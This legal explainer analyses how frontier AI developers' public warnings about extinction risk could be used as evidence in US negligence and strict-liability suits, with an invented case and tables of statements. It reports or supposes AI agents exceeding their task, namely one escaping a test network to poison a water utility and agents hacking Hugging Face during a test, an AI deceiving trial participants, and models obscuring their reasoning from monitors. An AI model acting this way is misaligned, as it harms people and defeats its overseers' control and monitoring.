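# AI developers' public statements on extinction risk as evidence of foreseeable danger

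## What a plaintiff must prove, and how a defendant's own words can help

Leaders of the companies that develop the most advanced general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models have warned for years that their technology could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction. These developers include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement on extinction risk that several chief executives signed. Some executives have also given catastrophe estimates, which are probabilities that AI will cause extinction or another extreme outcome. Developers also publish safety frameworks, which are policies that list dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each one triggers.

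The speakers were addressing the public, lawmakers and investors, but their words can also serve as evidence. If an AI system injures someone in the United States who then sues, the developer may argue that nobody could have expected such an accident, or that the danger was too small to call for special legal treatment. Both arguments are harder to make if the developer's chief executive has publicly described the danger, though how much harder depends on what the plaintiff must prove.

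### Negligence and strict liability

Such a suit falls under tort law, which lets people claim compensation for most civil wrongs other than breaking a contract. Each of the fifty states has its own tort law, which judges have built up case by case and legislatures can change.

The default rule is negligence. Everyone must take reasonable care not to harm other people's bodies or property, and the plaintiff must show that the defendant failed to do so and caused the injury as a result. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a developer whose researchers test a model's abilities by prompting it to write a computer worm. The worm escapes through a flaw in the test environment and damages property around the world. The developer may have to pay, but only if it failed to take precautions that a reasonable company would have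 taken. The risk must also have been foreseeable, meaning that a reasonable person in the developer's position would have recognised it beforehand.

Developers' warnings help a plaintiff prove foreseeability. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that when developers acknowledge that others could seriously misuse their models, this tends to support a finding that the misuse was foreseeable. They add that foreseeability is flexible in practice, and that courts sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because liability seems unfair. A plaintiff must also prove more than foreseeability to win a negligence case. An executive who warns of a danger and then spends heavily to prevent it may have taken all the care the law requires.

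Under strict liability, a plaintiff does not have to prove that the defendant was careless. *Your AI Breaks It?*, an essay for general readers by the law professor Gabriel Weil, gives the examples of rubble from a neighbour's dynamite and a bite from a neighbour's pet tiger. The neighbour pays, however careful he was. The plaintiff must still prove that the activity caused the injury, and the injury must come from the danger that made the activity subject to strict liability. *The Restatement (Third) of Torts and Traditional Strict Liability* (Simons, 2009) quotes an old illustration. The keeper of an escaped bear pays if it mauls someone, but if the bear falls asleep on a dark road and a careful driver runs into it, the keeper does not pay unless he was negligent. A plaintiff who relies on warnings about extinction faces a similar problem, because the injury in the lawsuit will be much smaller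 than extinction.

### The test for an abnormally dangerous activity

Strict liability has one rule for wild animals, such as tigers, and another for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite. The second is the one that matters for AI. Its best-known modern wording comes from the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars that summarises the common law in volumes called Restatements. A Restatement has no legal force until a court adopts it.

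Section 20 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, as reproduced in Lewis & Clark Law School course notes, makes anyone who carries on an abnormally dangerous activity strictly liable for the physical harm that results. An activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a "foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and if it is not one of common usage.

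In the first condition, "foreseeable" means the same as it does in negligence, so strict liability does not cover dangers that nobody had reason to suspect. A risk is "highly significant" if it is large when likelihood and severity are considered together, so a fairly small chance of a very great harm can be enough.

"Physical harm" means injury to people or damage to property, which excludes much of what AI systems have done so far. After an OpenAI model broke into outside computer services during testing, Porcaro (2026) argued in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that such events should carry strict liability. "Ultrahazardous" is the older term for "abnormally dangerous". Porcaro concedes, however, that the doctrine has traditionally covered injuries and property damage rather than stolen data and financial loss.

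The last requirement is that the danger remains even when all actors, not only the defendant, take reasonable care. A careful blasting crew, for example, can still send debris somewhere unexpected. If ordinary precautions would have removed the danger, negligence law can deal with the case and section 20 does not apply. Proof that a developer skipped an effective safeguard therefore helps the plaintiff's negligence claim but hurts the strict liability claim, since it suggests that care would have worked. A developer that argues no careful company could have prevented the accident strengthens its defense against negligence but supports the strict liability claim. Plaintiffs usually deal with this conflict by pleading both claims in the alternative.

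The second condition, common usage, explains why motorists do not face strict liability even though careful driving still kills people. Simons traces the Restatement's reasoning to reciprocity: drivers impose the risk of driving on one another, whereas a blasting company imposes a risk on neighbours who impose nothing comparable on it. Shavell (2018) considers the condition a mistake and argues that strict liability would be desirable for some common activities too. The condition remains part of the test, so the result depends largely on whether a court describes the activity as using AI, which is common, or as training frontier models (the most capable ones), which only a handful of companies do.

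Many courts still use the older test in section 520 of the Restatement (Second), which weighs six factors: the degree of risk, the likely severity of the harm, whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk, how uncommon the activity is, whether it suits its location, and whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community. States differ in which version they follow. Maine's highest court adopted the Second Restatement's rule in a blasting case that Open Casebook reprints.

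The choice matters to a developer because the sixth factor in section 520 is the value of the activity. In a state that follows that section, a developer can argue directly that new medicines and scientific discoveries outweigh the danger. Simons points out that the Third Restatement expressly rejected value as a factor. A developer therefore cannot make that direct argument under section 20.

### Judge and jury

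Courts generally leave it to the judge to decide whether an activity is abnormally dangerous. Weil explained in an interview with Filan, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, that this is a question of law, whereas juries decide questions of fact, such as whether a defendant in a negligence case took enough care.

A plaintiff may therefore have to use an executive's warnings to persuade a judge long before any jury hears them. The first occasion is often a motion to dismiss, in which the defendant argues that the complaint would fail even if every fact in it were true. Specific allegations matter a lot at that stage. In a case described in the notes to the Illinois pattern jury instructions, the state's appellate court held that a plaintiff suing over a warehouse full of highly flammable chemicals had not alleged enough facts to show an abnormally dangerous activity. The notes also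 cite a federal ruling that making PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals, was not abnormally dangerous. A complaint against an AI developer can at least supply the kind of facts missing in the warehouse case by quoting the company's own descriptions of the danger.

The next stage is summary judgment, when a judge decides whether the evidence leaves anything for a trial to settle. Allegations no longer suffice, and the plaintiff needs admissible evidence. An opinion from Washington Courts reviews one such ruling. A worker at a recycling yard was injured when someone punctured a scrap tank and it released chlorine, and he sued the supplier for negligence and for an abnormally dangerous activity.

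### Party admissions and judicial admissions

The main obstacle to admitting a past remark is the rule against hearsay. Hearsay is an out-of-court statement offered to prove that its content is true, and courts exclude it unless another rule allows it. One such rule covers party admissions, which need not be confessions despite the name. Under this rule, a party's opponent may offer the party's own statement for its truth, or a statement by someone whose words count as the party's.

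Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which names five AI companies as defendants, cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a roughly 25 percent chance that the future of AI goes very badly. If the plaintiffs used that estimate against Anthropic to prove that the danger is real, they would offer it as a party admission. Anthropic could still contest it by calling Amodei to explain the remark or by bringing experts who think the figure is far too high. The estimate is not a party admission against Google, because Amodei does not speak for Google.

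A judicial admission is a formal concession made within the case, and it binds the party that makes it. Suppose a complaint alleges that the defendant trained the model that caused the harm, and the defendant's written answer admits this. The plaintiff then needs no evidence on the point, and the defendant may not dispute it later. Interviews, blog posts and signatures on open letters do not bind the defendant in this way. Even if a lawyer says that a chief executive "admitted" the risk of extinction in one of them, the statement is only evidence, which the judge or jury may find weak.

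### Whether frontier AI fits the test

As of early December 2026, no court is known to have decided whether training or deploying frontier AI is an abnormally dangerous activity. The first rulings on harm from AI models concern other legal theories. Porcaro wrote in July 2026 that it was only a matter of time before someone argued in court that it is, and scholars disagree about how a court should rule.

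Weil has made the fullest case for strict liability. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) starts from the premise that developers create risks for outsiders without bearing the cost. Negligence only partly corrects this, because reasonable care requires a company to follow well-established safety practices but gives it little reason to look for better ones. Strict liability would give it that reason. It would also spare courts from deciding what careful engineering looks like in a field where, according to Weil, nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable systems safe.

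Nobody can collect damages after an extinction, or from a company that the award has bankrupted, so Weil proposes adding punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have gone much worse. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives 100 people into taking part, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected cost is 0.002 × $1 trillion, or $2 billion, so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000. This would be difficult under current law, which generally reserves punitive damages for malice or recklessness.

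A plaintiff could not put an executive's catastrophe estimate straight into that sum, because such estimates usually concern the future of AI as a whole. Weil told Filan that the relevant probability is the one that the people who trained and deployed the particular system should have assigned to it.

Weil is more cautious about existing doctrine than his proposal might suggest. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which first appeared in January 2024, he treats the common-usage condition as easily met because frontier training takes enormous computing resources. He considers the first condition harder to meet. In an online comment quoting the paper, he repeated that the question "is likely to be controversial" and that calling any software project abnormally dangerous would be "a substantial doctrinal innovation". He still believes the evidence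 supports that step, and he objected when another writer said he thought it very unlikely that advanced AI could meet the legal definition.

The leading argument for relying on negligence is in Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*. Ramakrishnan observes that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to developers today. Two of the article's objections to strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities are doctrinal. First, courts have generally refused to impose it on those who sell or distribute dangerous things, as opposed to those who use them. In gun cases, they attribute the danger to improper use rather than to the sale. Second, as more companies learn to build models with dangerous abilities, it will become harder to claim that building them is uncommon.

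Ramakrishnan also doubts that courts could separate abnormally dangerous AI from the rest. An agent that can attack critical infrastructure unaided looks abnormally dangerous, but a model that finds flaws in sophisticated code, or in simple code, is a less clear case. He argues that the only sensible way to sort such abilities is to consider how much risk each one poses and what justifies releasing it, which courts already do in negligence cases.

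The deepest disagreement is about benefits. Strict liability makes a developer pay for all the harm its model does, while other people get much of the benefit. Ramakrishnan argues that a developer that must pay whenever someone misuses information about safe doses of a medicine will train its model to refuse far too many ordinary questions. Weil would reward the benefits separately, through grants and tax credits. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy doesn't change the incentive to refuse any particular question. He would instead keep negligence and make it easier to prove by letting a jury infer carelessness from a clear malfunction.

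Ramakrishnan's argument is most persuasive for everyday misuse of a widely available model. It is weaker for an agent that escapes from a developer's own computers, because no sale has taken place and van der Merwe and colleagues describe courts' reluctance as covering dangerous objects that have left the maker's control. But they also report that courts generally hesitate to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities. In October 2026 the lawyer Donald Hawthorne asked in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk from AI agents.

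Legislatures could decide whether developers are strictly liable without waiting for a court to rule. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, has drafted a model bill that would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm their models cause. Under such a statute, a plaintiff would not need to persuade a judge that the activity meets the test in section 20.

### An invented case: the water utility

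Suppose a developer uses its own servers to test a new AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks by itself. The agent's task is a hacking exercise in a sealed network. The agent finds a route to the internet that nobody had noticed, breaks into the control system of a town's water utility and raises the dose of a caustic chemical used to treat the water. Sixty residents suffer burns to the mouth and throat. The developer had sealed its test network as well as its competitors seal theirs. The utility had put off a security update that might have kept the agent out.

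The residents sue the developer in a state that follows section 20, claiming negligence and, in the alternative, strict liability for an abnormally dangerous activity. None of them had used the developer's products. Their complaint quotes the chief executive, who signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk and later put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent. It also quotes the executive telling a Senate committee, a year before the accident, that AI agents might soon attack power and water systems without any human telling them to.

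In its answer, the developer admits that it trained the agent and was running it that day. It denies that the test was an abnormally dangerous activity and asks the judge to reject the strict liability claim before trial.

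## Which statements exist and what each one says

The residents' lawyers in the water utility case need the executive's exact words, the date and the occasion before they can argue about what the words prove. News reports are a poor substitute for the original statement. *AI superintelligence the greatest threat to humanity, says Sam Altman*, a Royal Gazette story about a 2025 open letter, attributed to that letter a sentence that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had published on his blog ten years earlier. A lawyer who repeated the mistake would present a warning written before OpenAI existed as a recent one from the head of the company.

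For each statement, the lawyers would record the speaker's role at the time, the outcome they named, and any probability or time span they gave. They would also record whether the speaker meant the company's own models, the whole field, or systems nobody has built yet.

### The extinction statement

The signatories of the May 30, 2023 extinction statement held that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety checked signatures by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

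The chief executives of OpenAI (Sam Altman), Anthropic (Dario Amodei) and Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis) signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. Other signatories include Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei; Mira Murati and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief technology officer and chief scientist; and two co-founders of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. According to the press release, no leader of Meta had signed.

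The statement includes no probability, date, or explanation of how AI might cause extinction, and it mentions no company's product. Someone could have signed it in good conscience whether they put the chance of extinction at one in ten thousand or one in two.

The press release describes the danger as coming from "advanced, future AI systems", a phrase that does not appear in the statement. A developer could use the phrase to argue that the signatories were not talking about any model in use at the time. That argument is weaker for later models, since a model trained in 2026 was a future system in 2023. The word "mitigating" in the statement may help a developer more, because it implies that care can reduce the risk, which would count against a strict liability claim.

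### What chief executives have said

Altman's warnings go back to his February 2015 blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1*, published while he was president of Y Combinator, a company that invests in startups. He called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". The word "probably" qualifies the ranking, and Altman did not estimate the probability of extinction. He wrote that other threats, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen but unlikely to kill every human. He also gave no date for such machines, which he thought might be ten or a hundred years away.

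A less well-known passage in the post may be more useful to the residents. Altman recalled learning as a student that programs often reach their goals in ways nobody predicted. He thought a machine might wipe people out through indifference while pursuing some other goal. An agent that breaks out of a sealed network to finish a hacking exercise fits that description on a far smaller scale.

Altman's tone has shifted several times since then. In January 2023, Bove (2023) reported his view that if AI goes badly, "it's lights-out for all of us". The Future of Life Institute, which records such remarks by company, found him more optimistic in 2025, when he wrote that living through the coming change would feel "impressive but manageable". By September 2026 he was alarmed again. In Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), he described models becoming superhuman in many capabilities and said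 "we are just sailing in unknown waters". He expected progress on safety to set the pace of releases from then on.

Amodei is best known for the 25 percent estimate examined below, but some of his other warnings are more specific. In 2023, as the Future of Life Institute notes, he told Congress that AI could make it possible to create biological weapons within two to three years. He gave no probability, but he specified a physical harm and a timeframe, which the 25 percent estimate lacks. In January 2026 he published a long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, in which he warned of a "real danger" of civilization-level damage unless people intervene quickly, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The essay concerns future AI more skilled than the most capable humans, which would work alone for days or weeks and could control laboratory equipment through a computer.

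Musk has estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe several times, describing a different outcome each time. Fortune (2024) reported that he told a conference in Riyadh in October 2024 that there was a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI "goes bad". In 2025, Senator Ted Cruz asked him about killer robots annihilating humanity. According to The Spectator's *Elon Musk's AI predictions should terrify us*, he answered 20 percent, or maybe 10, in five to ten years, the only one of these estimates with a time span. At a fan event the same year, according to the transcript that accompanies Gigafact's *I think it's 80%, maybe 90% likely to be awesome*, he said the future was 80 or 90 percent likely to be "awesome" and gave a 10 percent chance of a situation "like Terminator".

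Roytburg (2026) reported that Musk also told a federal jury in Oakland in April 2026 that AI "could kill us all". He was testifying in his own lawsuit against OpenAI, a competitor, which gives OpenAI a reason to discount the remark.

### Employees and a director

The most precise estimate from inside a developer came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Alignment means making AI systems pursue what people intend. In September 2026 his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger publicly agreed. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and personally putting the chance above 10 percent within the next decade. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence,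 meaning AI far more capable than people.

Hubinger's post gives an outcome, a number and a time span. He uses "we" to attribute the belief that AI could kill everyone to a group, but "I" to give the 10 percent estimate as his own.

Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction and that senior employees tend to be the most worried. Axios printed those words but left out his opening statement that he was posting in a personal capacity and not for Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) includes that qualification. The two reports also give different days for Coxon's resignation, so the residents' lawyers should save the original posts.

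Paul Christiano gave his warning the same month, when he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. The foundation says he also joined its safety committee and became a non-voting observer on the company's board. He wrote of a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He expected people to permanently lose control of superintelligence if developers built it without better alignment, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* quotes him as saying that "most people could die" in that case.

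Christiano put the risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three years. He did not restate the outcome beside the numbers, but his post is about loss of control, so a lawyer should not present them as estimates of extinction. He called the numbers subjective beliefs and said he had no model that could produce precise ones. He also wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but said his joining was not a criticism of OpenAI's practices in particular.

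### Company publications and the employees' letter

Developers have also described the danger in their own publications. In April 2025 Google DeepMind published a 145-page paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. In its complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund cites the paper for the claims that AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030 and that it could cause severe harms, including some that "permanently destroy humanity". The 2030 date refers only to AGI's arrival. The complaint takes the quoted phrase from a Fortune article, so a lawyer would still have to check the paper to see whether the researchers were predicting such harm or only listing what their safety work had to cover.

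Of the company essays, *An Alien Mind*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), comes closest to describing the company's own products as dangerous. The essay, which OpenAI published on its website on September 6, never mentions extinction and gives no probability. It does discuss the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Pachocki wrote that the agents kept to a rule against manipulating people but clearly failed to refrain from other actions outside the scope of their task.

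Pachocki also concedes that one of OpenAI's main safeguards, checking the reasoning its models write out as they work for signs of bad intentions, is getting weaker. The company's tests show this decline, which is partly because newer models are better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it out. He expects AI agents to be able to break into all but the most secure infrastructure, and he believes no developer has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Because the residents' injuries came from an agent in a utility's control system, the essay is better evidence for them than the extinction statement, provided that the essay appeared before the accident.

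Two months earlier, employees of several developers had published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The letter described "a real risk" that AI development would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. An early copy had 1,171 signatures, and Nolan later counted more than 1,300. Amodei and Pachocki signed, as did Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao, although Meta's leaders had not signed the extinction statement. A notice on the letter's web page states that the personal comments there do not necessarily represent any company's views. The notice mentions only the comments, so it is debatable whether the same is true of the signatures.

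The letter's signatories asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down. An Ars Technica report on a Florida lawsuit, reposted in Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026), overstated this request by describing both the letter and Pachocki's essay as calling for enforced slowdowns if necessary. The description is roughly fair to Pachocki, who wants mandatory safety standards as well as voluntary slowdowns.

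### Leaders who play the risk down

Meta's leaders have been the most dismissive. Yann LeCun, then the company's chief AI scientist, called worries about existential risk "complete B.S." in 2024. According to the Future of Life Institute, he argued that people should not worry about superintelligence until someone had at least a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, compared the debate to a moral panic.

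Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has taken a less clear position. In a 2024 interview he called deception by AI systems one of the "longer-term theoretical risks" and said Meta concentrated on risks it could already see, but he thought concern about biological weapons made a lot of sense. Irreplaceable Education Fund quotes a different remark, in which he listed cybersecurity, biological risk and keeping human control of superintelligence among "many important concerns". Meta's lawyers could easily answer a complaint that quoted only this second remark.

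Google's leaders differ on AI's risks. Hassabis has said that the world must take them as seriously as climate change. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told a Paris summit in February 2025 that "the biggest risk could be missing out". But in a podcast interview that year, quoted in Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), Pichai called the underlying risk "actually pretty high", though he was optimistic about avoiding disaster.

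These remarks let a developer argue that informed people disagreed about the danger. A plaintiff suing Meta also has much less to quote from the company's leaders than one suing Anthropic or OpenAI.

### The statements side by side

"None" in the table means the speaker gave no figure or period in the words quoted above. For the DeepMind paper, it means the passages in the complaint contain no figure or period.

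| Speaker and role at the time | Date | Outcome named | Probability | Time span | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, president of Y Combinator (blog post) | February 2015 | Threat to humanity's existence | None | None | Future systems |
| Altman, president of Y Combinator (on stage) | June 2015 | "End of the world" | "Probably most likely" | None | Whole field |
| Signatories of the extinction statement | May 2023 | Extinction | None | None | Whole field |
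| LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist | 2024 | Denies existential risk | None | None | Whole field |
| Musk, founder of xAI (Riyadh) | October 2024 | AI "goes bad" | 10–20% | None | Whole field |
| Musk, founder of xAI (Cruz interview) | 2025 | Annihilation of humanity | 20%, "maybe 10" | 5–10 years | Whole field |
| Pichai, Google's chief executive | 2025 | "Underlying risk" of doom | "Pretty high" | None | Whole field |
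| Google DeepMind (paper) | April 2025 | Severe harms, up to the destruction of humanity | None | None; AGI plausible by 2030 | Future systems |
| Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% | None | Whole field |
| Signatories of the employees' letter | July 2026 | Loss of understanding or control | "A real risk" | None | Future systems |
| Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist | September 2026 | Agents that exceed their task or break into infrastructure | None | Partly present, partly the next few years | Own models and whole field |
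| Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead | September 2026 | Death of all humans | Over 10% | 10 years | Whole field |
| Christiano, director of the OpenAI Foundation | September 2026 | Loss of control | 4%; 15% | 1 year; 3 years | Whole field and future systems |

Only Pachocki discusses specific models his own company had built, and he gives no probability. The people who give probabilities are talking about AI in general.

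### What Amodei's 25 percent asserts

At an Axios conference in Washington on September 17, 2025, interviewer Jim VandeHei asked Amodei for his "p(doom)", AI researchers' slang for the probability of a catastrophe. Axios explained the term to its readers as the chance that AI destroys humanity. Amodei said he hated the term, then put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 percent and the chance that they go "really, really well" at 75 percent.

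The answer shows that the head of a leading developer thought a very bad outcome had about a one-in-four chance. Axios noted that he had given the same number before, so it was not a slip. But the two figures add up to 100 percent and leave no room for a middling result, which suggests that he divided the outcomes roughly instead of calculating their odds. Axios later observed in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* that among AI researchers a 10 percent estimate can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

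Amodei did not say whether the bad outcome was extinction, when it would happen or whether Anthropic's models would cause it. He also did not say that it would involve physical harm, which section 20 requires. Much of the interview concerned jobs, and he predicted that unemployment could reach double digits. The headline of Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance* linked the figure to job losses and security risks, but the article later treated it as the chance of AI "dooming us all". Anthropic could argue that the figure refers to job losses and security risks. A plaintiff would answer that VandeHei had asked about doom and that nobody calls a recession doom. The plaintiff has the stronger argument, but 25 percent is still not an estimate of extinction risk, because nobody knows how much of it Amodei would assign to extinction rather than lesser disasters.

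The complaint by Irreplaceable Education Fund reports Amodei's 25 percent figure accurately, then adds that, according to him, the threat includes a large-scale biological attack. The footnote for that addition cites a news report from July 2023, two years before the interview. He may well have had such an attack in mind in 2025, but he did not say so in the quoted answer. A safer sentence would be: "In September 2025 Anthropic's chief executive put the chance that AI goes very badly at 25 percent, without defining the outcome or giving a date."

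### Altman's "end of the world" remark

Altman made his best-known remark in June 2015, in an on-stage interview at an Airbnb conference. Weinberger (2015), in *The head of Silicon Valley's most important startup farm*, reported it that day as "AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world", followed by "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies." Later versions have a softer first half, in which AI will "probably, most likely, sort of" lead to the end of the world. Only a recording can settle whether he said "sort of".

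The second half of Altman's line makes it a joke. Altman invested in startups for a living, and the humor is that an investor hears the world is ending and thinks about the companies he could fund before it does. In the Tom's Guide article *I think AI will probably lead to the end of the world*, Amanda Caswell complains that people usually share the quotation without its ending. She argues that it "wasn't a forecast" and that Altman was acknowledging the technology's great promise and great risk.

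Other evidence from the time suggests that Altman was worried all the same. In the same interview he said that if he were President Obama he would commit perhaps $100 billion to research on AI safety, and that he had recently invested in a company doing it. He had published his blog post about the threat to humanity less than four months earlier. Within days of the remark, Jesse Galef of the Future of Life Institute took it as a sincere concern, writing in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (2015) that Altman "didn't pull any punches".

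Altman's stage remark is best understood as a joke about a danger he took seriously. Read literally, "probably most likely" would put the chance of the world ending above 50 percent, but his blog post doesn't commit him to that. He wrote there that surviving superhuman machines "may not be possible", without giving odds. A lawyer who wants to show what Altman believed in 2015 should therefore rely on the blog post, which he wrote carefully and showed to other people in draft, and should quote the stage remark, if at all, in full.

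## Getting a statement admitted against the company

Before a jury can hear any of these quotations, the residents' lawyers must persuade the judge to admit them. The developer may object that a statement is hearsay, that it would unfairly prejudice the jury, or that the executive had a constitutional right to make it. The judge rules on each statement separately and may admit it against only some defendants or for only some purposes.

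The rules also differ between courts. A federal court applies the Federal Rules of Evidence even when the claim rests on state tort law, while a state court applies its own state's rules. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have their headquarters in California, whose rules make it harder than the federal rules do to use an employee's words against an employer. A researcher's post could therefore be admissible in federal court in San Francisco but not in state court there.

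### Whose statement it is

In federal court, the residents would rely on Federal Rule of Evidence 801(d)(2), which lists the statements that a party's opponent may offer for their truth (*Rule 801. Definitions That Apply to This Article; Exclusions from Hearsay*). California has similar provisions in its Evidence Code, and Florida has them in section 90.803(18), *Hearsay exceptions; availability of declarant immaterial* (Florida Statutes, 2025). The table shows when the hearsay rule does not bar a statement in each system.

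| Who made the statement | Federal Rule 801(d)(2) | California Evidence Code | Florida section 90.803(18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The party | (A): yes | § 1220: yes | (a): yes |
| Someone else, but the party adopted it | (B): yes | § 1221: yes, if the party knew its content | (b): yes |
| Someone the party authorised to speak on the subject | (C): yes | § 1222: yes; authority may be implied | (c): yes, if "specifically authorized" |
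| An employee or other agent without authority to speak | (D): yes, if it concerns the job and the person still held it | No equivalent | (d): yes, on the same terms as the federal rule |

All three systems also admit some statements by a party's co-conspirators. That would help a plaintiff only if there were proof that developers had conspired with one another.

The simplest case is a party's own statement offered against that party. If the residents sue the chief executive personally as well as the company, they may offer his statements against him, whether he was speaking for himself or for the company. But those statements are not automatically admissible against the company, which is the defendant with enough money to pay sixty injured people.

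A party can also adopt words that someone else wrote. Signatories of the extinction statement did this by endorsing a sentence that the Center for AI Safety published. Adoption can also be implicit. In teaching notes from Indiana University, a tenant tells the landlord that the parking lot is dark and creepy, and the landlord installs more lights in response. A developer that received a warning from its safety team and then paid for the recommended fix might have adopted the warning in the same way, although a separate rule limits the use of safety measures taken after an accident as evidence.

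Silence can count as adoption if a person would normally have protested. The federal drafters' notes, reprinted in the US Code (2013), treat this as a question of probable human behavior. An argument from silence would be weak against a developer that merely ignored an employee's post on X, because large companies leave most such posts unanswered.

Authorised statements include those of a press officer and most of what a developer publishes under its own name, such as Google DeepMind's paper on AGI. Pachocki's essay on OpenAI's website also counts, because the company chose to publish its chief scientist's views.

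### Employees who have no authority to speak

Federal law and California law differ most over statements by ordinary employees. Courts used to ask whether making the statement was part of the employee's job. They usually excluded damaging statements because few employers hire people to make them, according to the drafters' notes in the US Code. The federal rule now requires only that the statement concern a matter within the scope of the job.

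California almost made the same change in the 1960s, when the state's Law Revision Commission proposed a similar rule for the new Evidence Code. According to the commission's staff memorandum *Comparison of Evidence Code with Federal Rules* (2003), the commission gave the example of a chauffeur who says after a crash that it wasn't his fault, because his boss lost his head and grabbed the wheel. The rule would have let the injured person use that remark against the boss. The commission dropped the proposal after a State Bar committee objected that employees' statements in complex business cases may rest on faulty knowledge or on inaccurate reports of what others said.

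The staff raised the question again in 2003. By then email had made careless remarks by employees much more common, which strengthened the objection, but the staff noted that excluding such messages might hide corporate wrongdoing. Two law professors who studied the code for the commission, in 1976 and 2002, recommended the federal approach. As of November 2026, section 1222 of the California Evidence Code still requires that the party authorised the speaker.

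Florida follows the federal approach, and its courts apply it to employees of any rank. In *Poitier v. School Board of Broward County* (Florida District Court of Appeal, 1985), a student slipped on a wet cafeteria floor. A school custodian told her mother that the staff had failed to put up the usual ropes and signs and knew better. The trial judge excluded the remark after the school board argued that the custodian was not an officer or executive. The appeals court ordered a new trial because the remark's admissibility depended only on the custodian's duties.

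### Applying the rules to AI developers

Suppose the chief executive in the water utility case testifies that he signed the extinction statement as a private citizen. That testimony would probably not keep the statement out in federal court. The statement's subject has to fall within his job, and the dangers of AI are part of the job of anyone who runs an AI company, but he need not have been acting for the company when he signed.

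Whether he signed in a private capacity would matter more in a California court, because the residents would have to show that he had authority to speak for the company. They could point out that the statement's web page lists signatories by job title and that he often discussed AI risk on the company's behalf. A judge would probably infer authority from those facts. The company would have a better argument if he had written at the time that he was signing only for himself.

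Statements by Anthropic's researchers are a harder case. Hubinger leads alignment science and his extinction estimate concerns that work, so a federal court could admit it against Anthropic. Marks wrote that he was posting in a personal capacity, but that would not decide the matter under the federal rule, because he too posted about his field while employed there. A court would probably exclude the same statement from an Anthropic payroll employee.

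In California, Marks's disclaimer is close to an express denial of authority to speak for the company, and Hubinger's use of "I" also suggests that he was speaking for himself. The residents could instead call either man as a witness. If he testified that the danger was negligible, they could use the post as an earlier inconsistent statement. This is one of several ways the California Law Revision Commission staff describe to get a statement admitted without satisfying section 1222.

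The plaintiff must also prove that the speaker worked for the company. Under the federal rule, the judge considers the statement itself but needs other evidence too, so a post that begins "I work at Anthropic" is not enough on its own. Payroll records would easily prove the employment.

Altman's warnings from February and June 2015 predate OpenAI, which he co-founded that December. He could not have been its employee or authorised spokesman at the time, so those provisions do not cover the warnings. The residents could use the statements against Altman himself if he were a defendant. Against OpenAI, they would do better to ask him under oath whether he still held those views while he was running the company. If he said yes, they would hardly need the blog post.

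A former employee's statement may come too late for the employee provision. Coxon posted his warning about extinction on resigning from Anthropic. If he posted it after his last day, the provision does not apply, however much he learned on the job. News reports disagree about the date of his resignation, so the plaintiff would need Anthropic's employment records. Anything relevant that he wrote at work before leaving remains usable in federal court, and he can also testify.

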